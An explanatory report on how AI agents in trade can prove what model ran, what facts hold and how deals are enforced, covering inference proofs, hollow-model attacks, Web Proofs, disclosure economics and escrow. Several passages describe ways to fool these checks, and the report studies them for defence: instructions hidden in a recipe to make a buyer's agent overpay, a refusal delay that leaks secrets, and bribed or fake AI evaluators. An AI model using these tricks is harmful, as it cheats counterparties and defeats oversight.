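An agent that could answer two different challenges for the same k could subtract one answer from the other and work out x. An agent that doesn't know x can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and here its chance of guessing the right one is one in eleven. Real systems use numbers so large that the chance of a correct guess is negligible.

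The exchange also reveals nothing about x, because anyone can, without knowing x, invent a record that looks exactly like a real one. They choose c and s first and work backwards to the opening message.

The agent can produce the proof without the checker taking part. It computes the challenge as a hash of the public values and its own opening message, so it cannot choose a convenient challenge, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

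### Proving a run of a language model

For a language model, the weights take the place of the secret number, and the statement is y = F(W, x, r). Most of the computation in F is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Checking a matrix multiplication takes much less computation than doing it. If the provider states that A times B equals C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes three million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ.

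Inference proofs extend this idea to a checker that never sees the weights:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model and makes cryptographic commitments to the intermediate results.
3. A hash of all this determines random challenges, which combine a huge number of equations into a few. If one of the original equations is false, the combined ones almost certainly fail.
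4. The provider reveals values at a few random positions, masked so that they disclose nothing about the weights, and the checker tests them against the cryptographic commitments.

These equations have to hold exactly, but ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers change the order depending on how busy they are. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen model set to always choose the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

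Most provers therefore work with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider must serve that same version. The conversion changes the model slightly. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

Arithmetic with remainders can also make a false equation look true, since numbers such as 5 and 28 leave the same remainder after division by 23. Solberg therefore also proves that every number stays within bounds that rule out such coincidences.

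### What proofs cost now

Until recently, proofs of this kind were far too slow to use. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues quoted about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an older system, zkLLM, which needed 388 seconds for one inference with the same model.

Three systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the first, FlashProve, which Anthropic released with researchers from several universities and companies. Solberg's Sable and Song's FlashProve-Next followed. Song is an independent researcher, and FlashProve-Next is not a new version of Anthropic's system.

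| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | One reply in 450 s |
| Time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times | About 103 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB | 8 MiB |
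| Time to check | 17 s | 19 s | 11 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes, though part of the security proof is unfinished |
| Works with ordinary floating-point serving | No | No | Yes |

The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The overhead ratios are only roughly comparable, because each project measured against a different way of running the model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the model FlashProve used. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

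Running a model once is very cheap, so a proof can be affordable even at 41 or 94 times the cost of a normal run. Solberg puts the proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If the part's price is in dollars, that is trivial compared with the $70 the verdict releases, but it is more than the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents.

Sellers of cheap services could prove a random sample of their replies. Song suggests 1%, which would roughly double the total computing. With p = 0.01, the condition pL ≥ gain requires a penalty of at least 100 times what the provider saves on one reply. A company with thousands of customers has that much to lose. But a supplier that could gain 50 by faking a single verdict would need to face a penalty of at least 5,000, so the contract should require a proof of every verdict that releases money.

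### What each proof leaves out

Exactly what a system proves matters more than its speed. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Solberg built a competing system, but Ticong's independent report, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, is consistent with this account. Ticong notes that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

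The judge in the buyer's contract answers with one word, so these limits would not matter much for it. The lab report and instructions would still have to fit into 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, and the judge would have to be the whole-number model. FlashProve hides only the model's weights, not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. A proof in Lean establishes the protocol's security, but the fast checking program has no such guarantee. FlashProve is still a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it for Claude.

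A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the point at which the model stops. Because the proofs are not zero-knowledge, they would leak the weights of a closed model after about 20,000 uses. Solberg therefore recommends them for open models and for auditors.

FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its usual software. After each reply, the provider cryptographically commits to the intermediate results, and the proof checks a random sample of them, allowing for rounding. A dishonest provider could generate proofs repeatedly until the sample misses the false steps. But if half of the computation is false, 105 random checks all miss the false half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts have almost no chance of success.

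The weakness is the threshold. At the default of 50%, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Tightening the threshold to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money affect nearly the whole computation. This is convincing when a provider quietly swaps in a cheaper model, but it doesn't help the buyer if the provider runs the right model and then changes "fail" to "pass". Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

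### Fingerprints and re-running with the same seed

A checker that has its own copy of the model can use much lighter methods. *TOPLOC* makes a fingerprint from the strongest values in the model's last hidden layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy and compares the values. Checking is often three to five times faster than the original run because the checker doesn't have to generate the text token by token.

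In tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization. They also point out a more basic limit, which is that the provider could write any text, run the real model over it, and send valid fingerprints. The fingerprints show only that the model could process the text, so they can't prove that the model wrote it.

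Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by fixing the seed. Many systems pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. With the same seed, the checker gets the same random numbers, and more than 98% of its tokens match the provider's. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. If the checker's totals are 4.10 for "fail" and 4.08 for "pass", a provider's answer of "pass" could be due to rounding. If the totals were 7 and 4, rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

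Over 300 tokens, these differences separate a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A variant that uses fingerprints needs only two tokens, but it can't check the sampling. Token-DiFR requires no extra work from the provider, but it needs evidence from many tokens, and small deviations are harder to detect if the provider and the checker use different GPUs. A contract that relies on it should have the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, to provide more text to test. Even then, the supplier could reverse a close verdict with little risk of detection.

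Other proposals aim to spare the checker from re-running the model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit cryptographically to the model's internal values and later open the layers that the checker selects. On a Llama-2 model, this added less than 1% to the provider's time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that committing to a full run took 5.8 milliseconds. Both give statistical evidence instead of a full proof, because the checker sees only a few of the values.

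For closed models, none of the methods that need the checker's own copy will work, because the customer has no copy to run.

### Several runners and a referee

Two companies can run the same model on the same input. If their answers agree, the buyer accepts the answer. If they disagree, a referee can find the culprit without repeating the whole run:

1. Both companies record a hash of the model's state after every step.
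2. The referee compares the hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first.
3. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until it finds the first step on which the two differ.
4. It carries out that one step and sees who was wrong.

A 1,000-token reply from a model with 64 layers takes 64,000 steps, so the search takes 16 rounds. Another version uses less computation because it requires only one run. It gives others a period in which to challenge that run, so it works only if somebody has a reason to check. *Toward Web 4.0* lists this version as a "fraud proof".

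The honest runners must agree to the last digit, and forcing this slows the computation. Song reports that Verde, a reproducible system, slows a single GPU by 58–98%. The method also requires at least one honest runner, but an operator can set up several companies that all back one another's results. Every runner sees the prompt and has the weights, so the method suits an open judge model, where the buyer and the supplier can each run a copy. They have opposite interests, so neither is likely to cover for the other.

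### Proofs about hollow models

A cryptographic commitment to hidden weights fixes them without revealing them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit this. The provider announces a large model and publishes a commitment to weights of the right number and shape, but chooses them so that much of the model does nothing, for instance by having whole layers pass their input on unchanged. It can then answer customers with the small model hidden inside. Every proof is valid, because the large model with these weights would give the same output.

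In their test, a model with 6 layers passed for one with 12 layers and twice the width. Customers' requests took no longer than before, whereas a genuine model of the larger size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write each token. Producing the proof took as much work as for a genuine large model, so the trick saves money mainly when the provider proves only occasional replies.

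The hidden weights also need not belong to a useful model. A supplier could use a model that outputs "pass" for every input and still prove that each verdict came from that model.

Gong and colleagues consider several remedies. The provider could prove that its weights are not mostly zeros, but this makes every proof require more computation, and a careful dishonest provider could find other weights that do equally little. Auditors could ask unexpected questions or test how the model behaves with parts disabled, which makes cheating riskier but doesn't rule it out. Running the model in attested hardware brings back the problems of attestation.

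If a model's weights are public, anyone can compute the cryptographic commitment from them and check that it matches the agent's. For a closed model, the most useful step is probably for an independent evaluator to test the model behind a particular commitment and publish the results. A proof then connects each reply to a model with known abilities. A buyer who needs an AI judge that reads lab reports correctly, for example, has little reason to care how many parameters it has.

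### Agents that call a closed model

Many agents are small programs that run on the operator's server, send prompts to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and act on the replies. The operator can alter a reply before the agent acts on it, or write one itself. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

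Their remedy is a verifiable execution trace, a record of the agent's steps with evidence for each. An identity document lists the agent's components, such as its model and tools, and the type of proof each requires. For calls to a closed model, they recommend Web Proofs, which show that a particular website sent a particular reply and can keep passwords and private prompts hidden. A call with a Web Proof usually took less than three times as long as an ordinary one. For public data such as prices, a relay inside a trusted execution environment was often sufficient and had lower overhead. The researchers used both methods in a trading agent that proved each of its decisions.

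A Web Proof of the judge's verdict would show that it came from the model company's service. The buyer still has to trust that the company ran the model it advertises, because Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified. This is often acceptable, since a large AI company has no stake in the sale of one machine part.

The operator can also suppress outputs. If the supplier's server runs the judge twenty times and submits only the one "pass", the proof of that run is still genuine. The contract can prevent this by having the buyer, or someone with no interest in the result, run the judge.

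### A proven model can still break a promise

All these methods provide evidence about what has already happened. The buyer also wants to know whether the supplier's agent will deliver next week, and knowing which model it runs helps little with that. In Shi and colleagues' games, the same model could keep its word in one game and often break it in another, so even perfect proof of which model was running would have left the other players unsure what it would do in a new game.

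The agent's instructions can matter as much as its model, as Sajja and Zimmermann found in their catering simulation. A proof can show that the supplier hasn't changed its hidden prompt since publishing a cryptographic commitment to it, but the buyer still doesn't know whether the prompt tells the agent to honour its deals. The supplier can also switch models later, unless the contract requires a new proof at each step.

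An attestation gives the buyer more assurance when it covers a short program whose code the buyer's agent can read. Suppose the program's only rule is to place the factory order when the payment of 70 arrives, and an attestation shows that the program is running and that it alone holds the key to the order account. The buyer then has good reason to expect the order, whichever language model negotiated the price, although the supplier can still switch off the machine once it has the money.

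## How can an agent prove facts about the world without giving away secrets?

A proof can cover everything a program did, because the output follows from the code and the inputs. But much of what a buyer wants to know about a supplier isn't the output of any program. Suppose the supplier's agent claims that its parts meet the specification, that making each part emits at most 10 kg of carbon dioxide, and that the company is solvent. The evidence is in test results, energy bills and accounts, which the supplier has good reason to keep confidential. For example, a buyer who was offering 70 for a part would probably offer less after seeing that it costs 50 to make.

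*Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from the new Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), uses almost the same example. The centre plans to build mechanisms that tie data to their sources, and proofs that turn those data into evidence without disclosing them. These address separate problems, because the buyer needs to know both whether the records were true when made and whether the supplier's claim follows from them. Cryptography can settle whether the claim follows, but the buyer has to rely on a meter, an auditor or some other institution for the truth of the records.

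### One claim from source to check

Take the carbon claim. The supplier holds three signed credentials for November, which are records signed by someone in a position to know the facts:

| Record | Signed by | Confidential figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | Electricity company | 40,000 kWh |
| Carbon emitted in making the steel | Steel mill | 24,000 kg |
| Parts made | Auditor | 4,000 |

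If a public table lists electricity at 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the factory's electricity accounts for 8,000 kg. The total is 32,000 kg, or 8 kg per part.

1. The buyer's agent sends its limit of 10 kg, a list of the signers it trusts with their public keys, and a random number that ties the proof to this deal.
2. The supplier's agent makes a zero-knowledge proof that it holds three records for the same factory and month, that keys on the list signed them, and that 0.2 × electricity + steel carbon is at most 10 × parts.
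3. The buyer's agent checks the proof. It learns that the recorded footprint is within the limit, but not how much the factory produces or which of the listed mills supplies it.

Suppose the factory also runs a diesel generator that emits 12,000 kg a month. The true footprint is then 11 kg per part, even though all three records are accurate and the proof is valid. A signature on a record doesn't show that no other relevant record was left out. Proofs of solvency have the same problem, because a bank can sign for the money it holds and the loans it has made, but not for what the supplier owes to others. An auditor has to examine the whole company and sign for the total. The proof then keeps the accounts private, but the total is only as accurate as the audit.

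Signers also have their own interests. An electricity company loses revenue if it understates consumption, so its figure is unlikely to be too low. But a steel mill benefits from a low carbon figure, and an auditor may want to keep the supplier as a client. The buyer can again ask whether a signer would lose more from a false record than it would gain, given the chance of discovery.

A sensor's owner can tamper with it, so an agent that relies on its readings needs a way to verify that they are authentic. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, treats this problem as a subject for fundamental research. One existing tool is the physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny variations from its manufacture. This can show which thermometer produced a reading, but not whether someone cooled the thermometer with an ice pack first.

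### Showing part of a certificate or web page

Selective disclosure can prove many claims without a zero-knowledge proof. For example, a laboratory that has made twelve measurements for a supplier makes a separate cryptographic commitment to each one and signs the list. The supplier can then reveal three measurements for the buyer's agent to check against the list, while the other nine stay hidden. The method takes very little computing, but it can only reveal a measurement's exact value or keep it hidden, so it can't prove that a hidden figure is below a limit.

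Some institutions show customers their records on a website but don't sign them. A saved copy of a bank's page proves little, because the supplier could have edited it. A recording of the encrypted connection doesn't prove the page is real either, because the supplier's computer holds the same session keys as the bank's and could have forged the reply. Web Proofs, which Grigor and colleagues used for calls to closed models, can solve this by splitting the supplier's side of the session keys between the supplier and a second party. This prevents the supplier from forging a reply on its own, without letting the second party read the page. The buyer's agent can act as the second party or trust an independent one. The supplier can then prove that its balance exceeds 50,000 without revealing the balance, though the proof doesn't rule out that it borrowed the money shortly beforehand.

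The supplier can also mislead by choosing which true results to show. The laboratory test in the buyer's contract passes 40% of inferior parts. If the supplier sends in five inferior parts, the chance that at least one passes is

**1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%,**

and the supplier can present that certificate alone. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more. Suppose the receiver is very unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by showing only some of their results. The sender then does worse, in every equilibrium, than if it could rule out extra tests. An honest supplier therefore has its own reason to want a laboratory that signs the number of tests as well as the results. The buyer could also choose the sample itself.

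### Reading silence as bad news

Should a buyer worry if a supplier offers no proof? Suppose three types of supplier are equally common, and their parts are worth 100, 80 and 60 to buyers. Buyers can't tell the types apart, and they compete with each other until the price equals the average value of the parts they expect to get. Suppliers can prove their quality at no cost, and nobody can prove a false claim.

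1. If every supplier stays silent, the price is 80. The best supplier can get 100 by proving its quality, so it does.
2. Buyers now know that a silent supplier is one of the other two, and offer 70. The middle supplier can get 80 with a proof, so it also discloses.
3. Only the worst supplier remains silent, and buyers offer it 60.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it happens even with a single seller who will never meet the buyer again, because rational buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

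This reasoning affects what a zero-knowledge proof can hide. In Grossman's example, a seller who labels a box "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Similarly, if a supplier chooses its own carbon limit and proves "at most 10 kg", the buyer should infer that the figure is 10, because a supplier with a figure of 8 would have proved "at most 8". Either proof reveals the number the supplier meant to keep secret. The limit hides the figure better if the buyer or an industry standard sets it and suppliers can't prove anything stricter.

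Unravelling can stop early when proofs are costly. If a proof costs 15, the best supplier still discloses, because the 85 it keeps is more than it could get by staying silent. The middle supplier would keep only 65 after paying for a proof, so it stays silent and gets 70. The worst supplier also gets 70, for a part worth 60.

It can also stop because honest suppliers may have no evidence to show. Suppose half of each type have no signed records. The good and middle suppliers with records disclose them, so the silent group consists of all the suppliers without records and the bad suppliers that have them. The average value of this group is 75, so a bad supplier with records gains 15 by staying silent. This is likely to be common while few factories have meters or auditors that sign data for agents.

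Human buyers also tend to be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. An agent can avoid this error by scoring a missing proof as the worst possible value, but that would be unfair to suppliers that can't obtain a proof.

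### Disclosing only to a party that has committed itself

A good supplier may stay silent because the buyer could use the evidence against it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which one party can disclose information to another, which can then use it to set terms that leave the first party no better off than without a deal. In some equilibria, the first party ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

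*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in to confirm its strength, but they would also see which of two sites is its weak point. The first country would attack if it knew the weak site, but it won't guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong country therefore keeps inspectors out. If the first country thinks it is probably facing a weak army, it offers less than a strong country will accept, and they fight.

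A supplier can face a similar choice. Its delivery records would prove that it delivers on time, but they also name the mill that makes its special steel, and the buyer could order from that mill directly.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional commitments that cover information as well as actions. Each side submits a program that discloses its private information and plays its part in an agreed plan only if the other side's program will do the same. A side that submits anything else learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it, including the efficient ones.

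In earlier work by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not verifiably disclose anything. An equilibrium therefore also had to give players no reason to lie about their private information, and in some standard bargaining problems no efficient outcome meets that requirement. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement because the programs act on verified facts.

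The programs could check each other's exact text, as CliqueBot does, but DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more robust version based on Oesterheld's simulating program. With a small probability e, it discloses and cooperates without simulating further. All the programs read the same random numbers, so they stop simulating together, and the chain ends even with three or more players. The price is that a cheat can gain a little, at most

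**(1 − e)⁻² − 1**

times the largest payoff in the game. That is about 2% when e is 0.01 and 23% when e is 0.1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time. The programs also have to control every harmful use of the information, which is difficult in practice. A program that controls the buyer's payments can't stop the purchasing manager from calling the steel mill, so it would be safer if the manager never learned the mill's name.

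### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

Selling an idea is a clear example of this problem, because the buyer won't pay before seeing the idea and doesn't need to pay afterwards. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer's and seller's agents discuss the idea inside a trusted execution environment, which deletes everything if they can't agree.

Suppose the supplier has invented a heat treatment that is worth 1,000 to the buyer, and could earn 400 from it alone. Without protection, it reveals nothing and earns the 400. With the hardware, the deal goes as follows:

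1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the supplier gives its agent the full recipe.
2. Inside the hardware, the supplier's agent shows the recipe to the buyer's agent, which works out what it is worth.
3. The agents bargain. If they share the gain of 600 equally, the price is 700, and the buyer gains 300.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the recipe to the buyer and the money to the supplier. If either refuses, it deletes the session.

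Proving the recipe's properties in zero knowledge may not be enough, because a buyer who doesn't know what the item is can't tell which questions to ask. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who thinks it is getting a forklift. The seller proves that the item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the item is an elephant. A proof can also give away a valuable secret just by showing that something is possible, as with the first nuclear chain reaction.

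The scheme depends on the hardware being secure. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that a minimum number of them would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe only if its value is below a limit that depends on how many providers must collude, how likely they are to be caught and what they would lose if caught. If the secret is worth more than that, the seller should disclose only as much of it as the limit allows. Physical attacks on such hardware in 2025 suggest that the limit could be low when the buyer owns the machine.

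The model also assumes that the agents' mistakes are random. In one example where an idea is worth at most 1, the buyer still profits on average with errors of up to 0.4, or up to 0.6 if its agent's budget is capped. But a dishonest seller's agent can cause errors on purpose, for instance by hiding instructions in the recipe that tell the buyer's agent to overpay. The budget cap still limits the loss, but if the hardware keeps no transcript, the buyer may have no evidence of what happened. Deletion doesn't stop every leak. A buyer's agent could delay its refusal by a number of seconds that encodes part of the recipe, so the program should end every failed session at a fixed time.

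ARIA describes a more everyday use for forgetting, in which a borrower shows their financial history to a lender and can verify that it is gone after the decision. The hardware can provide evidence that its program never let the data out, but nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere.

### When the other side controls what an agent sees

An agent in such a negotiation has to decide whether the protection is real. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, point out that a language model runs in the same way inside protected hardware and outside it, so it knows only what its context window (the text it receives) tells it. They asked ten models to reply to an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. These are the averages over 2,000 runs:

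| What the seller's agent was told | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| No protected hardware | 0.30 |
| Protected hardware, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| Protected hardware, and a tool reports a valid attestation | 0.47 |
| Protected hardware, and a tool reports a failed attestation | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim in the prompt raised disclosure by almost half. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful check varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2's barely changed, and GPT-4o disclosed about 71% less than when it had only the claim.

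Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. Their set-up supports an even more worrying reading, because there was no protected hardware and the tool's answers were invented. The models that disclosed most after a "valid" attestation were therefore giving away secrets in an unprotected environment, and a model that was reluctant to disclose was right. The experiment shows how models respond to reports of security, and more disclosure doesn't mean better judgement.

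However well an agent reasons, it can't verify a claim if its counterparty controls all its inputs. For example, a supplier that hosts the buyer's agent can fake the bank's page, the auditor's signature and the tool that checks the signature, and so decide the result of every check the agent runs.

The principal should therefore let ordinary code, rather than the agent, decide whether to send the secret. This code can run on the principal's own machine, hold the trusted public keys, and check the attestation before sending the secret, encrypted so that only the attested program can read it. The same code can control access to the key that authorises payments, as AP2 suggests. This stops the counterparty from faking the check, but it doesn't help if the records were false at the source.

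AI developers have the same difficulty when they want their own models to believe them. *Being honest with AIs*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, which makes it hard to offer an AI a credible deal. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, published by the research organisation Forethought in May 2026, acknowledges that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. A model that has learned this has reason to doubt a genuine offer. An honesty policy could give the model some reason to believe the developer, but the model would still need a way to know that the message came from the developer.

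### What ARIA and CCTI plan to test

CCTI announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. Its central hypothesis, still unproven, is that cryptographic proofs will let agents reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not. Bottazzi and Park describe the closest experiment so far, a trial in the board game Diplomacy, where players make secret alliances. But language models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI-style rules than when they negotiated normally. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had. If so, good cryptography won't produce more deals until agents, or the software around them, use it.

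The grant is part of Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million that also funds open-source tools for negotiation and security, and basic research on topics such as authentic sensor data. ARIA acknowledges that making more of the physical world verifiable could make surveillance easier.

Its largest test will be the Arena, which should open in early 2027. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page describes a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. Such trials could show whether proofs lead to more and better deals. Because the products and machines will be real, attackers may also be able to target the meters and records that the proofs rely on.

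## What makes sure that agreed terms are carried out?

Evidence that the part meets the specification doesn't by itself trigger payment. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on settling payments between agents, points out that a payment system transfers money without checking whether anyone delivered the service. If a lawsuit over 70 isn't worth the cost, the buyer and supplier need another way to connect the evidence to the payment.

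### Preventing a breach or paying for it

Some mechanisms stop a party from breaking the terms, and others compensate the victim afterwards. A payment provider can prevent a breach by refusing to pay 90 when the buyer's limit is 75. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an insurance program that pays a user when a verifier finds that an agent broke a rule, for example by paying a merchant that was not on the approved list. A deposit goes to the user if the claim succeeds and to the agent's provider if it fails, which discourages false claims. If the insurance fund is short of money, the program records the payout as a debt and pays it later, so the user's protection depends on someone topping up the fund.

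Compensation works well when money can repair the damage. A buyer that gets its 70 back, plus something for the delay, has little reason to complain. But as Ciliberto and colleagues note, compensation cannot undo every harm. If a travel agent sends a family's passport to a criminal, a refund won't make the passport private again. Prevention is better in such cases, but a mechanism that blocks harmful actions may also block useful ones.

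*Quantifying Trust* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its proposed standard holds an agent's fee until an evaluator has checked the evidence, and then either pays the agent or refunds the client. The client can also buy cover against losses, in which case the agent has to post collateral.

### How good does the check have to be?

With escrow, the buyer pays the 70 to a third party or a program instead of to the supplier. The supplier can see that the money is there before it spends 50 on production. The holder pays the supplier after accepting a proof of delivery, and refunds the buyer if no acceptable proof arrives by the deadline.

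Escrow can't force the supplier to make the part, but it changes what the supplier earns by not making it. Suppose a false proof of delivery passes with probability e. A supplier that makes nothing and submits a false proof earns 70e on average, while a supplier that delivers earns 20. Delivering is at least as good if

**70e ≤ 20,**

so e must be at most 2/7, or about 0.29. A check that misses one fake in four is therefore good enough.

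If the check is worse than that, the supplier can add a bond, a deposit that it loses if the holder rejects its proof. With a bond of B, the condition becomes

**70e − B(1 − e) ≤ 20.**

At e = 0.5, the bond has to be at least 30. At e = 0.8, it has to be at least 180.

Honest suppliers also face a risk, because the holder may reject a genuine proof. Let r be the probability of that, and suppose the part fits only this buyer's machine, so a rejected supplier is left with nothing. An honest supplier then earns 20 − (70 + B)r on average, and the condition for delivering works out at

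**(70 + B)(1 − e − r) ≥ 50.**

The 70 + B is what the supplier forgoes when its proof fails, and the 50 is what it saves by making nothing. The middle term measures how much more often a genuine proof passes than a false one. These are the smallest bonds that satisfy the condition:

| Chance that a false proof passes | Bond if genuine proofs always pass | Bond if 10% of genuine proofs fail | Honest supplier's average profit in that case |
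|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 55 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 430 | −30 |

In the last row, an honest supplier would lose money if it posted a bond large enough to deter cheating, so it would refuse to sell at 70. The buyer would do better to pay for a more accurate check than to demand a larger bond.

Escrow also helps with the inferior steel. The laboratory test passes 95% of good parts, which cost 50 to make, and 40% of inferior ones, which cost 20. If the holder pays 70 for each part that passes and nothing for the rest, the supplier earns an average of 0.95 × 70 − 50 = 16.5 on a good part and 0.4 × 70 − 20 = 8 on an inferior one. Escrow alone is enough here, whereas a fine of about 55 would be needed if the buyer paid regardless of the result. But the test has to happen before the holder releases the money. If the test always passed good parts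 but caught only one inferior part in ten, the supplier would need to have 300 at stake, made up of the 70 payment and a bond of 230.

### When either side may be lying

If the buyer's word decides whether the holder pays, the buyer can take the part and deny that it arrived. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) proposes a way to discourage both sides from lying. A buyer that disputes delivery has to bet a fixed sum that it can convince an arbiter. If the supplier gives in, the buyer gets its money back. If the supplier matches the bet, the arbiter decides who wins. The winner gets its own bet back plus the money in escrow, and the loser's bet pays for the arbiter's time.

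Suppose the bet is 70 and the arbiter is wrong one time in five:

- A supplier that delivered nothing would lose 42 on average by fighting (0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 70), so it gives in.
- A supplier that delivered would gain 42 by fighting instead of giving in, so it matches the bet.
- A buyer that has the part and disputes anyway can expect 100 − 0.8 × 140 = −12, compared with 30 if it accepts the part.

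Neither side gains by lying, so there should be no disputes for the arbiter to settle. Schwartzbach proves that some size of bet achieves this whenever the arbiter is wrong less than half the time, and that a bet equal to the price always works.

The result assumes that both sides care only about money and can afford the bet. A supplier without a spare 70 has to give in even when it is right. If a rival is willing to lose money to hurt the supplier, an honest supplier that fights loses both the payment and its bet one time in five. The contract also assumes that a buyer who doesn't respond has received the goods and that a supplier who doesn't answer a dispute never sent them. An agent that crashes when a response is due could therefore lose the money, so its principal needs an alarm or a backup.

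Using an AI agent as the arbiter creates more ways to cheat. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals Protocol, a third agent called an evaluator assesses the work before the escrow pays out. A survey of security in agent commerce, also titled *SoK*, lists four attacks on this arrangement. The supplier can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker can also register many fake evaluators so that one is more likely to be chosen, or insert its own evaluator by getting a transaction onto the blockchain just before the real assignment.

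In the buyer's trade, a supplier that makes nothing would pay the evaluator up to 50 for a false approval, because it would still keep at least the 20 it could have earned honestly. The evaluator must therefore expect to lose more than 50 if it takes the bribe. Losing a fee of a few cents would not deter it, but losing a bond or valuable future work could.

### Smart contracts depend on outside reports

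A smart contract can replace the person or company that holds the money. It pays out when its conditions are met, and neither side can stop it unless the code allows it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system in one. In its example, one agent hires another to do a computation. The money goes into the contract, the second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and pays. The paper concludes that the agents don't need to trust each other, only the code and the blockchain.

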